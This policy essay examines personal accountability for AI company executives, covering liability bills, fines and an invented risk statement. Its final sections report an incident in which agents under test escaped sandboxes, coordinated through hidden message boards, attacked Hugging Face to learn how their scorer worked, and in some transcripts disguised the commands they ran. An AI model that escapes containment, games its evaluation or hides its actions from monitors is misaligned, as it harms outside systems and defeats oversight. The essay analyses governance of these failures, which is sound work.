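The EU's code of practice and the audits that six companies promised the White House could make the standard more specific. After a few rounds of audits, an investigator might be able to say that five developers monitor their agents during tests and the sixth does not, which would settle the simpler cases. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model is hiding its goals, so on that question an executive could be held responsible only for using the available methods and reporting the results honestly.

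Audits can also reward good paperwork even when a company ignores real risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. And AI changes so quickly that a standard based on last year's audits may already be out of date. A regulator would have to revise its guidance at least once a year, and would need staff who understood the work well enough to make those revisions.

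### Founders and their money

The largest of the three fines under the UK regime was Jes Staley's, at £1.1 million (about $1.5 million). To someone with $100 billion, that is like $1.50 to someone with $100,000. Boards also can't easily remove some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta.

A founder who doesn't notice a fine may still care a lot about running the company, so a ban from running it would probably be the most effective penalty. But a banned founder could still give orders as the main shareholder. UK law limits this problem in banking by requiring anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank to get the regulators' approval. No American regulator has this power over an AI developer. The US government might also hesitate to remove the head of a company it considers vital to competition with China.

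Deferred shares would work better on hired executives than on founders. The company could withhold part of each share award for five years and cancel it if the executive broke a duty. A founder who already owns shares outright has nothing to defer, unless the law makes him put some of them in a trust. Deferred shares also become more valuable if the company wins the race to build the best model, so on their own they give an executive another reason to hurry. The executive therefore needs to lose them for bad conduct even if the share price has gone up.

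### Who takes the blame?

A developer could appoint a safety officer with an impressive title and no authority, then dismiss that person when something goes wrong. Naming the people who can approve or stop the dangerous activity guards against this. For a release, those people are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, and the chief executive or a delegate at OpenAI. A safety officer would have the narrower duty of giving them accurate results and going to the board if they ignored those results. In the earlier property desk example, the chief risk officer had little to fear once she had told the board about the breach and pressed it to act.

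Executive accountability should cover more than the release decision, because models can do serious harm before anyone releases them. Somebody also has to answer for starting a training run, letting a model use the company's own systems, and restarting a test after a problem. At a large developer, different people will often make these decisions, and some will fall to an on-call engineer. It would be unfair to make that engineer the accountable executive, so the company should name the manager who decided what the engineer could approve alone.

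### Estimates that end up in court

In 1973 an engineer at General Motors estimated in a memo that deaths from fuel fires were costing the company $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.9 billion to six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. A lawyer at an AI company who remembers this case will probably advise staff not to write down that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people.

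A law could keep honest estimates out of lawsuits for damages. American law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, though lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could protect the estimate and the reasoning behind it, but leave test results, logs and emails available to the courts. The regulator would see everything, and the protection would end if somebody had knowingly written a false figure.

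This protection would disadvantage victims. A family suing after a disaster might be unable to show the jury that the company's own researchers had put the risk at 1 in 50. Companies would also be tempted to put embarrassing facts in any document the law protected. These would be fairly serious drawbacks if people were writing candid estimates anyway, but at present almost no developer publishes one.

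Careful companies may also have less to fear from written records than their lawyers think. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. Records still hurt a company that saw a danger and went ahead anyway, so they give companies a good incentive to act on the dangers they find. But a company could escape that incentive by never estimating its risks, so the law would have to require an estimate.

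### Proposals to punish executives

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, wants the leaders of AI companies to be personally liable. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls corporate fines "just another line item". He wants consequences for leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

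Tsetis argues from his own experience that personal exposure makes a manager worry about what is missing from a checklist, rather than only test what is on it. This is one executive's account of himself, though it fits the evidence from New England's banks. His industry does have an unusually strict rule. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 because there were rats in one of the company's warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so, not that he intended to break the law.

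Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could face prison.

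At a hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm explained why existing criminal law might not be enough. Hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If a thousand agents break into a company and no person intended it, there may be nobody to convict.

The bill avoids this problem, but a case against a frontier developer would then turn to the meaning of "reasonable safeguards". These companies test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. A court would have to decide what a careful developer does without a settled standard, in a case that could end in a prison sentence. The UK's offence of causing a bank to fail is much narrower, because the banker must have known of the danger. The Senate bill also places its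 duties on "developers", so a prosecutor seeking to convict an executive would still have to work out which one was responsible. A list of named responsibilities would help with that.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call reported that Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, and that most other Republicans at the hearing emphasized competition with China. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify.

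Florida is trying to hold Altman personally liable under existing law. In June 2026 it sued him and five OpenAI companies, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies partly on the state's consumer protection law and concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. If Florida wins, other states could try the same approach for a larger disaster, but only after it had happened.

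### Making companies pay instead

Some reformers would rather make companies pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that any American state could adopt. It would make developers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for a catastrophe however careful they had been. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI model had acted unexpectedly, and it could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers.

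Strict liability avoids the argument about reasonable steps, but victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which could be very hard after a pandemic. The bill may also apply to more than companies, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through day-to-day authority over training or releases, though not an individual board member without that authority. A chief executive might therefore owe the damages personally without having done anything wrong, much as a New England bank president did.

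The main weakness of any such law is that a company can't pay more than it has. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose that a developer could pay at most $200 billion, and that better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The safeguards would save the public an average of $16 billion a year but the developer only $200 million. A developer that considered only its own liability would not spend $1 billion on them.

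Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot, with those doing riskier work paying more. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. He took the idea from the state funds that pay customers when an insurance company fails.

If six developers could each pay $200 billion, the industry could cover $1.2 trillion, which is only 7.5% of the cost of the pandemic. One company could cover a loss like Hurricane Katrina's, which Friedman puts at $125 billion. The scheme therefore adds most for disasters that cost between $200 billion and $1.2 trillion.

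A company might take more risks if it expected others to share the costs. Friedman would normally make the others pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, but would consider exceptions, for example if that company were close to an important safety breakthrough. He also points out that the scheme is useless if courts rarely find the responsible company liable. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for outsiders to sue a developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

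Liability for companies and duties for executives can work together. Liability that could bankrupt a company gives its board a strong reason to discipline managers, and duties for executives let a regulator act on a manager's conduct before anyone is harmed.

### A specimen statement

The following statement is an illustration for an invented developer, and all its figures are made up.

In an illustrative risk appetite statement, a company accepts a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that its models contribute to an event that kills 10,000 or more people. Ten people, half from outside the company, estimate this chance separately every quarter. If the middle estimate is above the range, the company stops training and releasing new models. If it is within the range, the board votes on each new model and publishes its reasons. An estimate below the range does not excuse a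 breach of any of the four limits that named executives answer for. The head of research must ensure that no agent reaches the internet or contacts another agent without permission. If one does, staff pause the work within 30 minutes, and only the head of research may restart it, in writing. An outside auditor with access to the logs checks this limit. The head of security must ensure that monitors read at least 99.9% of agents' actions in training, testing and use. The outside auditor checks this every month, and a breach stops unmonitored work the same day. The head of safety must ensure that monitors catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, which outside testers choose and check. If the monitors miss this target, the models lose access to sensitive systems until they pass a new test. The chief executive must ensure that models seriously misbehave in fewer than 1 in a million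 ordinary tasks. Government examiners check this limit, and the company delays or withdraws a model that breaches it. The executive responsible for a limit reports any breach to the board within 24 hours and to the regulator within 72, and nobody may change a limit, or how the company measures it, during a breach. The company withholds half of each named executive's share awards for five years and cancels them if that executive hides a breach or lets work continue in spite of one.

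The overall tolerance can make the company stop, but no one loses pay because an estimate turned out to be wrong. The named people are accountable only for the four limits, which an outsider can check. The range is not useful for human extinction risk, which would need a far stricter tolerance that nobody could measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret code. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible.

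According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages in a system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

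METR's account is the best independent evidence, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigators would cover and could redact non-public information. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admitted knowing, while writing the report, that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, though they stood by their conclusions. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

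OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a longer timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file. |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and the internet. |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team opens an incident. It later rebuilds the download system, which happens to erase the message board. |
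| July 8 | Testing has resumed, and agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents. |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff had an earlier chance to stop on June 27, when a security alert led them to the message board, but those on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

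California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). No court has yet tested these claims.

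The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and no executive is named. California is seeking court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted another way, such as one violation for each customer the company misled.

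Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued in September for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

### The specimen applied to July 2026

OpenAI's agents would have breached the containment limit on May 12, and more seriously on May 26, which was 46 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The team that noticed them in late May would have had to pause the work, and the board would have heard within a day. On June 27 the staff on call would have needed the head of research's written approval to continue the test.

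OpenAI would also have breached the monitoring limit. It used automatic monitors to read its models' reasoning during much of its training and in most of its internal coding agents, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company had improved its monitoring techniques after learning what to look for.

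It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have met the detection limit. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised which command they had run. These were small trials, but a monitor that relied on such a transcript could miss real sabotage. The conduct limit would not have applied, because it covers ordinary use and the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

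The head of research and the head of security would have had to answer. If the head of research had approved the restart in July and could truthfully say that nobody had mentioned the message board, a regulator would still ask what he had done to find out, given that one team had seen it in May and another in June. The head of security would have to explain why the tests ran without monitors that the company already had. As in the tugboat case, the precaution was available and probably a small burden compared with the possible damage. The chief executive would be in trouble if he had known about the breaches and done nothing, or had never arranged for anyone to tell him.

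OpenAI's published account does not identify who approved the real restart. Since the incident, the company has been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes are sensible and suggest that responsibility was unclear before.

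The specimen would not have prevented the first escape. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and they found a new way out on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system. The specimen also would not have changed what the models had learned. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems had become more common during training, and that training had rewarded some of them. A pause in May would have helped only if somebody had used the time to fix this, or at least to turn on the monitors.

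A containment limit of zero might also be too strict to last. If California is right about the 80 incidents, OpenAI's head of research would have had to approve restarts so often that he might have started signing without reading. The limit would then have become as meaningless as the one Credit Suisse set for Archegos. A better limit might allow minor escapes that staff catch within minutes and require the full procedure only for those that reach another company or go unnoticed for a day.

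It is also easy to write a limit that covers an incident everyone already knows about. In 2025 a developer would probably have set limits on help with biological weapons, but might not have thought of messages between agents. The specimen would deal better with the next unfamiliar danger if the auditor read the company's full log of near misses every month and could require a new limit after finding a problem that none of the four existing limits covered.
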